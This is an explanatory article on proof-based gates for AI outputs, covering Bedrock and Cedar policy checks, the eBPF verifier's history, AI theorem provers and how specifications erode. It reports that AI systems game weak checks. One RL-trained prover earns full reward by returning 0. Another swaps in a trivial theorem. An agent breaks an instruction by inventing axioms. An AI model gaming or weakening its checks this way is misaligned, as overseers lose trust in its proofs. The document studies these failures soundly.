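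Some sentences have no single correct translation. "Every student read a book" may mean that all the students read the same book or that each read one of their own. Clark and Katz cite human audits in which up to 48% of sentences had more than one legitimate reading. The airline's policy was also ambiguous, because it offered a possible refund after a five-hour delay without making clear whether passengers who still travelled qualified. Better models can't settle such a question if the author never decided it, but the score will still be 1.0 if the models all happen to choose the same reading.

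Models also often make mistakes when they translate the rules themselves. At AWS, Acar and Goldweber (2026, *Safe Autoformalization*) had language models write several logical versions of security requirements. One requirement was that all requests to a payment service must be authenticated. One version accepted any valid credential, while another required both computers to present certificates and the request to carry a signed payment authorisation. If the service has to follow card-industry rules that require such authorisation, the first version is too weak, and a gate enforcing it would let violations through.

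Choosing the version that most translations agreed on produced an unsafe rule in 5 of 20 cases that experts judged. Having a model pick the most consistent version produced one in 2 of 20. On 152 further requirements, both methods did worse than the researchers' own method in 22% to 24% of cases, although that comparison uses their method as the standard. These results are about writing rules, not checking answers, and Bedrock's default requires all the models to agree. They are still a warning to owners who lower the threshold to 0.5, which lets a bare majority of the models decide.

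Both papers offer ways to depend less on a vote. Clark and Katz derive the possible readings of a sentence from a hand-built English grammar and use a solver to test whether the model's formula matches one of them. When the analysis is incomplete, the checker abstains. Its verdicts were almost always right, but most of the benchmarks consisted of short, rule-like sentences far simpler than an insurance contract. The checker also certifies any legitimate reading, including one that the sentence's author didn't intend.

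Acar and Goldweber have a solver rank the candidate rules from strictest to loosest. At each move to a looser rule, a language model judges whether the newly admitted cases satisfy the requirement. If the model wrongly refuses, the rule stays stricter than necessary, and only a wrong acceptance can admit a violation. This method chose no unsafe rule in the 20 expert-judged cases, whereas the same model without the ranking chose an unsafe rule in five and rejected every candidate in six more. Among the other 152 cases, the researchers confirmed at least three unsafe choices. The method still relies on a learned judgement, although it has no agreement threshold to lower.

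### A learned score inside a formal rule

Amazon also sells a gate whose rules need no translation when they run. Its AgentCore platform checks each tool call by an AI agent against rules written in Cedar, a permissions language. A rule might allow refunds below $500. AWS explains in *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* that a language model can draft such rules from plain English, while Cedar's analysis tool looks for errors such as a rule that permits everything. Cedar then applies the rules to each call without a model, and identical requests always get the same decision.

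In June 2026, AWS let customers add learned filters to the Cedar rules in AgentCore Policy. Jinno, a consultant, tested the feature in *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* (2026) with a rule that forbids a request when a filter's confidence score for violence exceeds the default threshold of 0.2. The rule blocked a threat in English. In one set-up, it blocked a repeated Japanese-language threat three times out of four, and Jinno suggests that the score was fluctuating around the threshold. Cedar presumably applied the rule correctly each time to a score that varied. According to Jinno, AWS advises customers in its documentation to collect scores in a log-only mode and choose a threshold that balances false alarms against misses.

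A formal rule language doesn't guarantee a formal gate. The refund limit in a Cedar rule compares the amount the agent requested with $500, so an auditor can check it exactly. The violence rule looks almost the same, but it compares a trained model's estimate with 0.2.

### Where the refusal record applies directly

The history of loosened refusal classifiers applies most directly to gates where a learned step feeds the checker at runtime and the owner sets how confident that step must be. Automated Reasoning checks and Jinno's violence rule both work this way, so an owner under pressure to block less can do so by changing one number.

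LeanGuard's policies, which people reviewed by hand, and Cedar rules without learned filters have no learned threshold to loosen. If a language model drafted a Cedar rule badly, the gate could still be too loose from the first day. But staff can read and correct the written rule, and loosening the gate further means editing it.

How much pressure Amazon's customers will feel to lower the threshold is uncertain. A checker that approves only 15% of good answers will annoy people, but an application can respond to the rest with a question or a rewrite, which is milder than a refusal. Some customers work in regulated industries and may want strictness. The default is the strictest setting, and Amazon's published work doesn't show how many customers have lowered it. The prediction that they will is based on the control's similarity to those on refusal classifiers, not on observed behaviour.

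A wrong translation that passes the threshold is in one respect worse than a refusal classifier's miss, because the application receives a VALID verdict with the rules that support it. AWS recommends storing both as verifiable proof, whereas a classifier issues no certificate of safety when it misses something. An auditor who checked only the logic would find nothing wrong. To catch the error, the auditor would have to compare the translated premises with what the employee wrote.

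## What happens to outputs that are neither proved nor refuted in time?

Even a gate with no learned step leaves some outputs undecided, and its owner must choose whether to block or release them. The longest public record of that choice comes from the Linux verifier for eBPF programs. Gbadamosi and colleagues date eBPF's entry into the kernel, the core of the operating system, to December 2014. Most of the record predates AI coding tools, but the kernel's developers face a similar pressure to loosen the verifier, because users keep bringing them safe programs that it rejects.

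### How the verifier checks a program

The specification lists things that a program must never do. According to *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025), a program must not touch memory outside the areas open to it, mistake one type of data for another, hold on to a lock, run forever or overflow its small working memory. Any of these could crash or hang the machine.

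*SafeBPF* (Lim and Han, 2024) divides the check into two passes. The first follows the program's possible routes and rejects unreachable instructions, jumps out of the program and endless loops. The second simulates the program one instruction at a time, without real data. For each register, a slot that holds one value, the verifier records the value's type and possible range. Where the program branches, the verifier follows both sides. If it reaches a point in a state that an earlier, safe route already covered, it skips the rest of the current route.

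The ranges are sometimes too wide. In *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*, a 2025 proposal to the kernel's developers, Sun describes a program that takes a number, checks that a copy of it is no more than 499, and uses the original as a position in a table of 501 bytes. This is safe, but the verifier doesn't apply the check on the copy to the original. A later instruction caps the original at 511, so the verifier calculates that the program might write past the end of the table, and rejects it. The simple checker in the refund example failed for the same reason.

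Following every route can also take too long. A program with 20 independent yes-or-no branches has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, routes, and skipping the covered ones doesn't always help. The verifier therefore counts the instructions it analyses, including repeats, and stops at a fixed limit, which serves as its proof budget. A contributor to LWN's *Comments on "Bounded loops in BPF for the 5.3 kernel"* writes that the verifier always halts "simply because it gives up after a while". The developer then gets a message that the program is too large, and the kernel does not run it, so the gate is fail-closed.

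### From 4,096 instructions to a million

eBPF originally had two limits. A program could contain at most 4,096 instructions, and the verifier would analyse only a fixed number in total. The second limit could stop even short programs, because the verifier may analyse the same instruction on hundreds of routes. Borkmann (2017) raised it in May 2017 to "a more adequate value".

Two years later Starovoitov (2019), one of eBPF's maintainers, made the verifier about 20 times faster on large programs and used the gain to raise the analysis limit from 130,000 instructions to one million. Analysing a million instructions took up to a tenth of a second and about 5 megabytes of memory. Starovoitov warned that large programs could still easily hit the new limit because the verifier worked by brute force.

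The patch that made the change, *bpf: increase complexity limit and maximum program size*, also raised the length limit to one million instructions for root, the administrator account. Starovoitov explained in the patch that the verifier had become fast enough to handle the extra work and that users had already found ways around the old limit. Some wrote scripts that compiled a program with a size setting of 100, tried to load it, and lowered the setting until the verifier accepted the program. Others split one program into a chain of up to 32 smaller ones. Starovoitov submitted the patch on April 1, 2019, and it was released in Linux 5.2.

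*Bounded loops in BPF programs* (Corbet, 2018) reported that the verifier banned every loop, since an endless one would hang the machine, and that the ban ruled out "a wide range of useful programs". Programmers worked around the ban by having the compiler write out the body of the loop once for each repetition. In June 2019, Starovoitov's *bpf: introduce bounded loops* replaced the ban by having the verifier simulate every repetition. If the simulation returns to exactly the same state, the verifier reports an infinite loop. Otherwise it continues until the loop ends or it reaches its instruction limit. A loop that counts to a million takes two instructions per step, so the verifier reaches its limit about halfway and rejects a program that was certain to finish.

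These changes did not alter the list of forbidden behaviour, and a larger budget lets no violations through as long as the checker is sound. But the old limits had also restricted how long a program could run, and the changes weakened that restriction. Without loops, a program of 4,096 instructions could execute at most 4,096 per run, and a chain of 32 such programs about 131,000. After the changes, a single program still had to finish, but it could execute up to about a million instructions and so occupy the kernel for much longer.

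The larger budget will also be hard to take back. The Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A* promises that future kernels will accept every program that earlier ones accepted.

### Who may use the larger budget

Only privileged users got longer programs and loops. *Did you know?* (2023), an article on the size limit, explains that the kernel still holds everybody else to 4,096 instructions. (Since Linux 5.8, an administrator has been able to grant a separate eBPF privilege without handing over full control.)

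This restriction limits the damage when the verifier wrongly accepts an unsafe program, because someone who already controls the machine gains little from running one. The verifier still enforces the same basic rules.

Developers disagreed about whether the verifier should also protect the kernel from untrusted code. In August 2019 Starovoitov asked another developer, Andy Lutomirski, whether the kernel community should work towards running arbitrary code from the internet in containers, which are isolated compartments that share one kernel. Lutomirski said yes, and argued that they shouldn't give up just because all software has bugs.

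Linux, by contrast, stopped letting unprivileged users load BPF programs by default. Gupta (2021) submitted the change in October 2021 as *bpf: Disallow unprivileged bpf by default*, and it became part of Linux 5.16. Gupta's stated reason was a hardware weakness. Processors save time by executing instructions before they know whether a program needs them, and an attacker who can load suitable code may infer secret data from the traces this leaves. Many distributions, the packaged versions of Linux that people install, had already made the same change, and an administrator can reverse it. Lim and Han instead attribute the distributions' decision to repeated discoveries that malicious programs could get past the verifier. Both problems existed, and the patch does not show how much each one mattered.

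Lim and Han report anecdotally that, with unprivileged users barred from loading eBPF programs, people who want eBPF inside an unprivileged container tend to have a privileged process load it for them, which defeats the purpose of the ban. Some developers still want to restore unprivileged access, and LWN's *Leading items* (2025) describes work on inserting speculation barriers, instructions that stop the processor from executing ahead, so that unprivileged users could do more.

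The restriction resembles the vetted access that AI companies now offer, except that a privileged Linux user's program still has to pass the verifier, while Anthropic relaxes its classifiers for approved users.

| Change | Date | Who benefits | Effect on the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier analyses up to 1 million instructions instead of 130,000 | April 2019 | All eBPF users | Unchanged if the verifier is sound |
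| Programs may contain up to 1 million instructions instead of 4,096 | April 2019 | Privileged users | Programs still finish, but may run longer |
| Loops allowed if the verifier can follow them to the end | June 2019 | Privileged users | Unchanged, but depends on new analysis code |
| Unprivileged eBPF off by default | October 2021 | Nobody directly | Unchanged, but fewer people may submit programs |

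### Safe programs that still fail

Jia and colleagues searched the records of three projects for changes that developers had made to satisfy the verifier. Two of the projects, Cilium and Katran, handle network traffic, and the third, Aya, is a toolkit for writing eBPF programs in Rust. The researchers found 72 such changes and confirmed that the original program was safe in every case. Their breakdown adds two problems reported by research projects:

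| Workaround | Cases |
|---|---|
| Split or simplify the program to fit the verifier's limits | 27 |
| Steer the compiler towards code that the verifier accepts | 22 |
| Rewrite the code so that the verifier can follow it | 15 |
| Avoid a bug in the verifier | 9 |
| Write a new version of a standard function | 1 |

Only the first row concerns the budget. In the other 47 cases, nearly two-thirds of the total, the verifier lost track of a fact, contained a bug, or expected the compiler to produce different code. More time would not have helped with most of these.

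The BMC project speeds up a widely used data store by answering some requests inside the kernel. Its design needed two eBPF programs, but its developers had to split them into seven to stay within the verifier's limit. They also had to cap the size of the data the programs could handle, which reduced the benefit to users. Linux has since raised the limit, though Jia and colleagues argue that the underlying problem remains.

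The verifier rejected one Cilium program for a reason unrelated to size. The compiler had copied a memory address as if it were an ordinary 32-bit number, so the verifier classed the copy as a number and rejected the program for using it as an address. The developers wrote that step in inline assembly, low-level code that the compiler leaves alone. Many eBPF programs pass only at one of the compiler's optimisation settings, because the verifier is built to check code of a particular form.

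The 72 changes show what kinds of workaround developers use, but not how often the verifier is wrong, since the researchers looked only for safe programs. In a broader study from July 2026, *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, Zheng, Ji and colleagues collected 936 reports from question sites, bug trackers and the kernel's own tests, and reproduced 235 rejections. They traced 191 of these (81%) to mistakes in the program. In the other 44, the source code was correct, and the rejection was due to the compiler in 18 cases, the environment in 14 and the verifier's own limitations in 12.

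Even this rate may not match what a typical developer sees, because people post about puzzling failures and not about ones they fix in a minute. The researchers also sorted cases by where the fix was made, so if a developer rewrote a safe program just to satisfy the verifier, the case could have been counted as a program mistake. Still, most rejections in the sample seem to have been justified, so an owner should be wary of treating every complaint as a sign that the gate is too strict.

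Developers often can't tell which kind of rejection they have. In 47% of the cases the kernel returned only a generic error code for an invalid request, and one message covered nine different root causes. The error marks the instruction where the verifier stopped, but the necessary fact may have been lost much earlier in the program. Linux developers have since redesigned the messages for Linux 7.3 to include the events that led to each failure, according to the Linux kernel's *History log of /linux/kernel/bpf/diagnostics.c* (2026). Better messages make rejections easier to deal with, but they don't make the verifier accept more programs.

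### Unsafe programs that passed

The verifier had to become more complex to accept more safe programs. In the conference abstract *Evolution of Value Tracking in the BPF Verifier*, Yu (2026) recalls that early eBPF programs couldn't read a table at a computed position because the verifier did not track values finely enough. Lim and Han found that the verifier grew from 5,245 lines of code in March 2019 to 15,274 in May 2024. When Starovoitov posted the loop patches in 2019, another developer replied that the verifier had become so complex that "it's very easy to miss issues".

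One error, catalogued as CVE-2021-3490, was in how the verifier tracked the range of 32-bit values. It let an unprivileged user read and write any part of the kernel's memory and then take over the machine. Lim and Han count 41 catalogued eBPF flaws from 2010 to 2023, of which 28 concerned memory safety. These figures don't prove that the verifier's growth caused the flaws, because they cover all of eBPF and Lim and Han don't compare them with the verifier's size year by year. But range tracking helps a verifier accept more programs, and a mistake in it can produce a false proof for a program that should be rejected.

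Such gaps still appear, and in May 2026 a developer fixed one involving functions that can end abnormally (Linux kernel, 2026). The verifier had checked only what happened when such a function returned normally, so a program could hold a lock while calling a function that might never return, leaving the lock held.

Sun's proposal would let the kernel accept more programs without trusting the code that does the hard reasoning. When the verifier reaches a check it can't pass, it writes down the fact it needs and sends it to a solver outside the kernel. For the 501-byte table, the fact is that the position never goes past the end. The solver returns a proof, the kernel checks each step, and the verifier continues. The solver may have more than 500,000 lines of code, but the kernel would have to trust only the code that writes down the fact and the checker, which has about 5,000 lines. The largest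 proofs, at about 8 megabytes, took up to three seconds to check.

Sun reports that this accepted 403 of 512 programs that the verifier had rejected, or 79%. When Starovoitov asked why the accompanying collection held about 1,500 files, Sun replied that many came from the same source code under different compiler settings, and that 512 remained after removing duplicates. Many of those 512 rejections probably still shared a few causes, so the share accepted could be quite different for the rejections that developers meet in practice. The proposal would apply only to privileged users.

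Researchers have also suggested checking programs while they run. Rex, built by Jia and colleagues, drops the verifier, requires programs in a restricted form of Rust, and uses a timer to stop any program that runs too long. A program can then run even if nobody has determined whether it finishes. In exchange, the kernel has to trust the Rust compiler and its tools. Lim and Han put these at about 1.6 million lines and object that the kernel could no longer check a program for itself. Their own design keeps the verifier and adds a sandbox that confines each program's memory access, with a slowdown of at most 4% in their main tests. A run-time check suits harms that a machine can stop at once, such as a stray memory access, but it would be little use for a payment that has already gone out.

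### What AI provers change

AI provers can find proofs that automatic tools miss. Besides the 50-problem rerun described earlier, Serbanuta and colleagues had agents running Claude Opus 5.5 attempt the whole VeriContest set in Lean. None of the 1,325 resulting theorems was left unresolved. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the total was $1,792. Each agent could submit up to 40 versions of a proof over three hours, but none needed more than seven.

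This isn't directly comparable with the best model's original 13.95%, since that model had only one attempt and the agents could revise their work using Lean's feedback. But a gate's owner cares whether a proof is eventually found, and here one always was. In a second, even cheaper run, a weaker model, GPT-6 Luna, tried each theorem first, and Opus 5.5 took over the 179 it failed to prove. The recorded cost was $643, although some sessions' costs weren't recorded.

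At such prices many owners could afford to settle their undecided outputs. The invented gate described earlier left 400 undecided each day, and trying to prove them all at the mean cost of $1.35 per proof would cost about $540 a day. Harder theorems cost much more. *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (Rögnvaldsson, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites systems that spent $40 to $50 per problem on university mathematics competitions. At $50 each, the 400 outputs would cost $20,000 a day, and releasing some of them unproved would start to look attractive.

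Outputs that violate the specification raise the cost, because a prover can spend its whole budget on one of them. Based on the figures above, each submission to the checker cost about $0.92, so 40 submissions would cost roughly $37, as much as 27 successful proofs. This is a rough upper estimate, since the agents could stop early if they judged a theorem false.

Rögnvaldsson and colleagues built a system that learns when to give up. Before each new attempt it estimates the chance of success, q, from how the earlier attempts failed, and the cost, c, from what they used. It continues only if

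q − λ × c > 0,

where λ is a number that the owner sets to say how much cost matters. Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 0.05 per dollar and the next attempt would cost $2. The system then tries again only if the estimated chance of success is above 10%. On 85 competition problems, this cut the cost by 28.9% on average for the same number solved.

A gate with this system would contain a learned estimate and an adjustable number, much like a refusal classifier. But because Lean still checks every proof, a bad estimate can only leave a provable output undecided. An owner who set λ too high to save money would still leave outputs undecided, which would create pressure to loosen something else. Serbanuta and colleagues saw a similar effect when they gave ten expensive theorems to a small model, Claude Haiku 5.5. At its lowest effort setting, the model abandoned each theorem within about two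 minutes, but at higher settings it proved all ten.

Provers also depend on the tools that translate a program into logic. For 27 of the 1,007 problems, these tools could not handle the program or its specification as written. The team re-encoded them, for example by replacing one kind of data store with a simpler one, and tested or argued that the meaning was unchanged. eBPF developers have rewritten safe programs for the same reason. Getting better at finding proofs would not have made these rewrites unnecessary.

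There is less evidence on whether AI can get rejected eBPF programs through the verifier. Zheng and colleagues gave three models 75 rejected programs together with the verifier's log. The best, GLM 5.2, repaired 28 on its first attempt. It repaired 38 when given, instead of the log, a diagnosis of where the program had lost the fact needed to pass verification. All three models were much weaker than the strongest available, so the test probably understates what AI can now do.

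### Proofs that break after small edits

The eBPF verifier has shown the same instability that Dafny's guide warns about. According to Starovoitov, before the 2019 changes, adding debugging statements sometimes made the verifier accept a program, and removing code sometimes made it reject one. Such failures are likely to annoy developers more than most, because developers expect a program that passed yesterday to pass today.

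Lean proofs avoid part of the problem because, as Serbanuta and colleagues point out, anyone can re-check a proof from the file alone, without repeating the proof search. But if a programmer edits the program, the theorem changes and the old proof may no longer work.

AI provers make such breakages cheaper to repair. In the 50-problem rerun with Verus, Opus 5.5 passed 18 problems on its first attempt and needed further tries for another 31, at a median cost of $0.92 per proof. Judging from these new proofs, a team whose proof broke after an edit might restore it for about a dollar and a few minutes' wait. The VeriContest runs don't show how often small edits break proofs, because the agents never changed a program after proving it.

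### Where the pressure went

For eBPF, the pressure to block less led mainly to a larger budget and a more complex checker. None of the changes made the verifier release programs it had left undecided. Developers also responded to the pressure by splitting programs, writing assembly by hand and dropping features.

The budget has not permanently removed the pressure. Zingerman (2026) explains in *SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier* that the verifier still steps through loops one repetition at a time, so even modest nested loops can reach the million-instruction limit. Zingerman proposes analysing loops without stepping through them, which would again expand what the checker does.

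The Linux verifier may have been easier to keep strict because administrators could run code without it. Someone with full control of a machine can load a kernel module, a piece of code that no verifier checks and that can crash the system. If blocked users of a gate for AI outputs had no such alternative, its owner might face much stronger demands to release undecided work.

Making the checker more complex weakened the guarantee the most. A fail-open rule leaves a record that nobody proved the output, but a program that exploited the 32-bit range error had passed the verifier like any other. If a gate has to accept more outputs, it is safer to let the prover grow and keep the checker small, as Sun proposed for Linux eleven years after eBPF first appeared.

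## Would pressure weaken the specification instead?

A larger proof budget or a more capable checker can get a safe program accepted when the eBPF verifier could not prove it safe, but neither can make a refuted output pass. That requires changing the output, changing the rule, or skipping the check.

### Better provers leave only the rule to complain about

The invented gate blocks 600 of 10,000 outputs a day, 200 of them refuted and 400 undecided. Suppose its owner buys a prover that can settle every case, and it proves 390 of the undecided outputs and refutes the other ten. The gate now blocks 210 outputs a day, about two-thirds fewer, but all of them break the specification, so every remaining complaint is about the specification itself.

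*Pre-QED* (2026) reaches a similar view from the practice of verifying software. It argues that AI agents can now write machine-checked proofs, so the bottleneck is now deciding what to prove rather than how to prove it.

Two facts count against the idea that the specification will usually be weakened. First, an agent can often change the output, for example by asking a customer for approval, and most of LeanGuard's denials had some remedy of this kind. Second, eBPF's list of forbidden behaviour survived a decade of complaints. But that list forbids things that almost nobody wants, such as crashing the machine, so a developer whose program really breaks it has a bug to fix. A refund cap is a rough substitute for a vaguer aim, not giving money away without good reason, so the shop may want an output that breaks the cap.

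Pressure is therefore most likely to weaken the specification where it only approximates what its owner cares about. This is an inference, because no study appears to have followed the owners of proof gates as they edited rules under pressure. Researchers have measured how often specifications are too weak and how AI systems behave when a weak one would help them pass.

### One exception too many

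The shop's cap on refunds, written formally, is:

    for every refund: refund ≤ price paid

As before, a parcel arrives damaged and the manager wants to pay $5 extra, here $65 to a customer who paid $60, which the gate blocks. After several such complaints, the owner adds an exception:

    for every refund: refund ≤ price paid, or a reason is on file

The AI agent that proposes refunds also fills in the reason. An "or" statement is true whenever either half is true, so the agent can write "goodwill" and prove that any refund complies. If refunds are whole dollars from $0 to $500, the new rule allows all 501 possible amounts for this customer, up from 61 under the old rule. Every proof still checks and the gate is still sound, but it no longer blocks any refunds.

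A narrower exception would also have satisfied the manager:

    for every refund: refund ≤ price paid, or
        (the warehouse recorded damage, and refund ≤ price paid + $5)

This allows 66 amounts if the warehouse recorded damage and 61 if it didn't.

A vacuous specification accepts every output, while a weak one excludes only some bad outputs. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting program whose specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies it. The paper's test set includes 182 Dafny examples whose formal contracts deliberately disagree with their English descriptions, and all 182 pass verification. The designers chose them that way, so this isn't a failure rate, but it shows that a successful proof doesn't reveal the mismatch.

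### How often are specifications too weak?

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested whether AI models can write a specification that exposes a faulty program. They collected 1,403 human-written C programs from programming contests, 903 of which gave wrong answers. Each model received the contest problem and one program, without being told whether the program was correct, and wrote a formal specification. A verifier then checked the program against it. A wrong program should fail this check if the specification matches the problem.

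| Model | Faithful specification, wrong program fails | Wrong program passes | Other failures, including invalid specifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 222 (25%) | 83 (9%) | 598 |
| GPT-5.5 | 235 (26%) | 33 (4%) | 635 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 219 (24%) | 69 (8%) | 615 |

When a wrong program passed, the specification had more often copied the program's mistake than been too loose to catch it. The figures are rough, because the automatic sorting agreed only moderately with human judges. The test also ran with the models' extended reasoning switched off, so it probably understates what they can do.

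The same experiment shows how a push for higher pass rates could spoil a specification. On correct programs, GPT-5.5's specifications led to successful proofs 25.2% of the time when it saw both the problem and the code, and 36.6% when it saw only the code. In one task, the program used the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1 to count the cells in a diamond shape that grows step by step. Given both, GPT-5.5 wrote a step-by-step definition that the verifier could not connect to the formula. Given only the code, it wrote that the answer must equal 2n(n − 1) + 1, which the verifier proved at once. If the formula had been wrong, a specification copied from the code would have contained the same error. An owner who rewarded staff or models for successful proofs would be rewarding this kind of copying.

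Repeated repair carried a similar risk. When Wang and colleagues let models revise specifications using the verifier's messages, GPT-5.5's specifications for wrong programs were faithful most often after one round and less often after that. They suggest that further repair may push a specification towards the faulty code.

Accidental errors are becoming rarer in at least one field. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had AI systems translate 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% of the statements from an agent built on GPT-5.2 as well formed, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful. Human reviewers confirmed most of the rejections. One statement about sets of matrices was false because Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, and the agent had not excluded such matrices.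 Letting the agent see Lean's error messages raised the share of well-formed statements by 49.3 percentage points, but statements that the judges did not accept as faithful made up 22.1 of those points.

Newer models did far better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had 83.3% of their statements accepted, with one attempt each and no tools. AI reviewers, which the researchers had tested against human labels, attributed only 4 of the 54 rejections to the translation. Nobody reviewed the accepted statements, and the models may have seen the textbooks in training because they are public. The result is still strong evidence that careless translation is a shrinking problem. It applies less well to a shop's refund policy, where the English text may itself leave out what the owner meant.

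People also write faulty specifications. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on five widely used collections of Lean problems and their variants. The checks raised 4,833 warnings across roughly 10,000 problems, and a machine could certify the defect for 398 of them. Some theorems had contradictory assumptions, which made them trivial to prove. These counts are not an error rate, because many problems appear in several variants.

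*Formal Conjectures* (2026) gives a better idea of the rate. It describes Google DeepMind's collection of 7,559 expert-reviewed mathematical statements in Lean. An audit of 100 statements found 14 that did not match their source. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as intended, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended. Careful authors therefore make specifications too strong as well as too weak.

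### Proving an easier statement

A system that earns a reward for each successful proof will exploit a weak specification if it finds one. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* describes training a small model this way on programming tasks in Dafny. The model's average score on new tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581 out of 1, partly because some specifications required very little. One task about packing cowbells required only that the answer not be negative, so the model returned 0 and received the full reward.

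The author then had another AI model grade all 2,334 Dafny tasks in a larger collection and kept the 1,149 whose specifications looked faithful and whose problems weren't trivial. The filter also removed easy tasks, so the rejected tasks were not all badly specified. Training on the 1,149 tasks gave a best score of only 0.247.

Other training methods guard against the same behaviour. *SpecRL* (2026), a method for training models to write specifications, gives no reward for empty ones such as "ensures true". The paper reports that these could otherwise outscore a meaningful attempt that failed to verify. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports that a prover replaced the theorem it had to prove with a trivial one of the same name.

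Software can stop an agent from weakening the specification if the specification is set in advance. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes an early system in which an AI agent spent 451 rounds proving a cryptographic library correct. A program checked after each round that the specification had not changed, and that rule held throughout. The ban on inventing axioms appeared only in the agent's instructions. The agent broke it, and an audit found 11 proofs that rested on invented axioms, all but one of them false for some inputs.

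Freezing a specification doesn't help if it was too easy from the start. In November 2025, Harmonic's AI prover Aristotle proved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a catalogue of Erdős's problems, confirmed in Lean Community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) that the proof was correct for the problem as Erdős had asked it in at least one source. But Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, pointed out that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, which made the problem follow from a known result. Aristotle had proved the statement as written, without cheating, but that statement was easier than the one mathematicians cared about.

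Translation can also make a claim easier to prove by correcting it. *FaithformBench* (2026) reports that Goedel, a model that turns mathematics into formal statements, often seemed to repair false statements silently as it translated them. If a gate used such a model to translate an AI system's reasoning before checking it, the gate could prove the repaired claim and release the original mistake.

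### Can anyone write an adequate specification?

A specification can weaken under pressure only if someone has written a useful one. Researchers disagree about how often useful specifications can be written for AI safety.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, distinguishes the properties people want, the specification, the program and reality, and sees a substantial gap at each step. A proof that a program meets its specification closes only the gap between those two. Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending proofs further with a mathematical model of the world, but Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the problem, since someone must then show that the model matches the world. The talk's main example is a proposal to make DNA synthesis machines prove that each sequence is safe for humans. Biologists don't yet know what much of the body's own genetic material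 does, so they could hardly specify which sequences are safe. Hatfield-Dodds still wants formal verification as one safety method among several.

Other sceptics point to the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers used formal verification on its software, but this covered faults inside the software, not the landing. These sceptics argue that the most important AI threats involve human bodies and minds, which are much harder to model than a spacecraft.

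Defenders of Guaranteed Safe AI, the approach that Dalrymple and colleagues set out, reply that a rule can mark out a region that is certainly safe and forbid the rest, without capturing everything people value. For DNA synthesis, they suggest checking whether any protein that a virus carries could get it into a human cell, which is much easier than simulating a whole body. A machine could also synthesise only sequences on a list that a biosafety board has approved. Defenders concede that the approach won't make chatbots safe, and recommend it for areas that science understands well, such as software and electrical grids. They add that anyone can read and criticise a written specification, and that AI tools can search it for surprising consequences.

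Both sides accept that people can verify narrow properties and that nobody can yet define harm in general, but they disagree about how much danger a narrow rule can prevent. Precise rules could prevent a great deal if an attacker must pass through a few checkpoints, such as a payment system or a DNA synthesizer, but they will miss most of the harm if it can arise from ordinary conversation. AI provers have improved enormously since 2024, which answers doubts about how much work proofs take but doesn't settle whether the formal model matches the world.

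The defenders' solution also makes pressure to weaken the specification more likely. They acknowledge that their rule about viral proteins would block some helpful gene therapies. Like a classifier's safety margin, a deliberately conservative specification blocks some legitimate uses, and the people it blocks will have good reasons to complain. A narrow rule that states exactly what its owner wants, such as never paying an account that isn't the customer's, should be easier to keep in place.

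### Telling a correction from an erosion

Changing a rule after it has blocked something is often right. LeanGuard's limit of one change per order was stricter than the shop policy it was supposed to enforce, so relaxing it to match the policy would lose nothing. Verification tools also revise specifications routinely. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) describes a tool in which AI agents judge whether each counterexample could really occur, and the contract is revised if it could not. This step can repair a bad rule, but it can also dismiss a real violation if the agents judge wrongly.

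A change to the rule is a correction if it brings the rule closer to a purpose its owner could have stated before the complaint, and an erosion if it lets through outputs that purpose was meant to exclude. The formal text doesn't contain the purpose, so no proof can show which kind a change is. A reader can still ask four questions about any proposed change, and the table applies them to the shop's two exceptions.

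| Question | Up to $5 extra for recorded damage | Any refund with a reason on file |
|---|---|---|
| Did the rule's purpose, as the owner would have put it before the complaint, allow the blocked output? | Yes, if the shop already meant to compensate customers for damage | Yes for the damaged parcel, but the purpose never allowed unlimited refunds |
| What is the worst output that only the new rule accepts? | $65 on a $60 purchase | $500 on a $60 purchase |
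| Do violations that the old rule rightly caught still fail? | Yes | No |
| Who supplies the facts that the exception depends on? | Warehouse staff | The agent that wants the refund approved |

A solver can answer the second question by searching for the largest refund that the new rule accepts and the old one rejects. Someone who pays for bad refunds should judge the answer, because the person who wanted the change will tend to look only at the case that prompted it.

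*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a check that suggests another way to test an exception. Its software replaces the statement to be proved with a meaningless placeholder and tries the old proof again. If the proof still works, it never depended on the statement, usually because the assumptions contradict each other. The team added this check after AI reviewers judged one statement faithful even though its assumptions could not all be true. For the refund rule, the owner could replace only the price cap with something false and re-run recent proofs. Any proof that still works relied on the exception, and if they all still work, the cap no longer has any effect.

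Owners who can't read formal languages can use the method that Amster and colleagues tested. One AI model describes the formal rule in plain English without seeing the original request, and another compares the description with that request. On the Dafny examples, this flagged 94.5% of the defective contracts and wrongly flagged about 8% of the good ones. Human reading alone can miss defects. *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes a specification for finding the elements that two lists share, which expert reviewers had labelled "strong". An automatic test showed that it would accept wrong programs.

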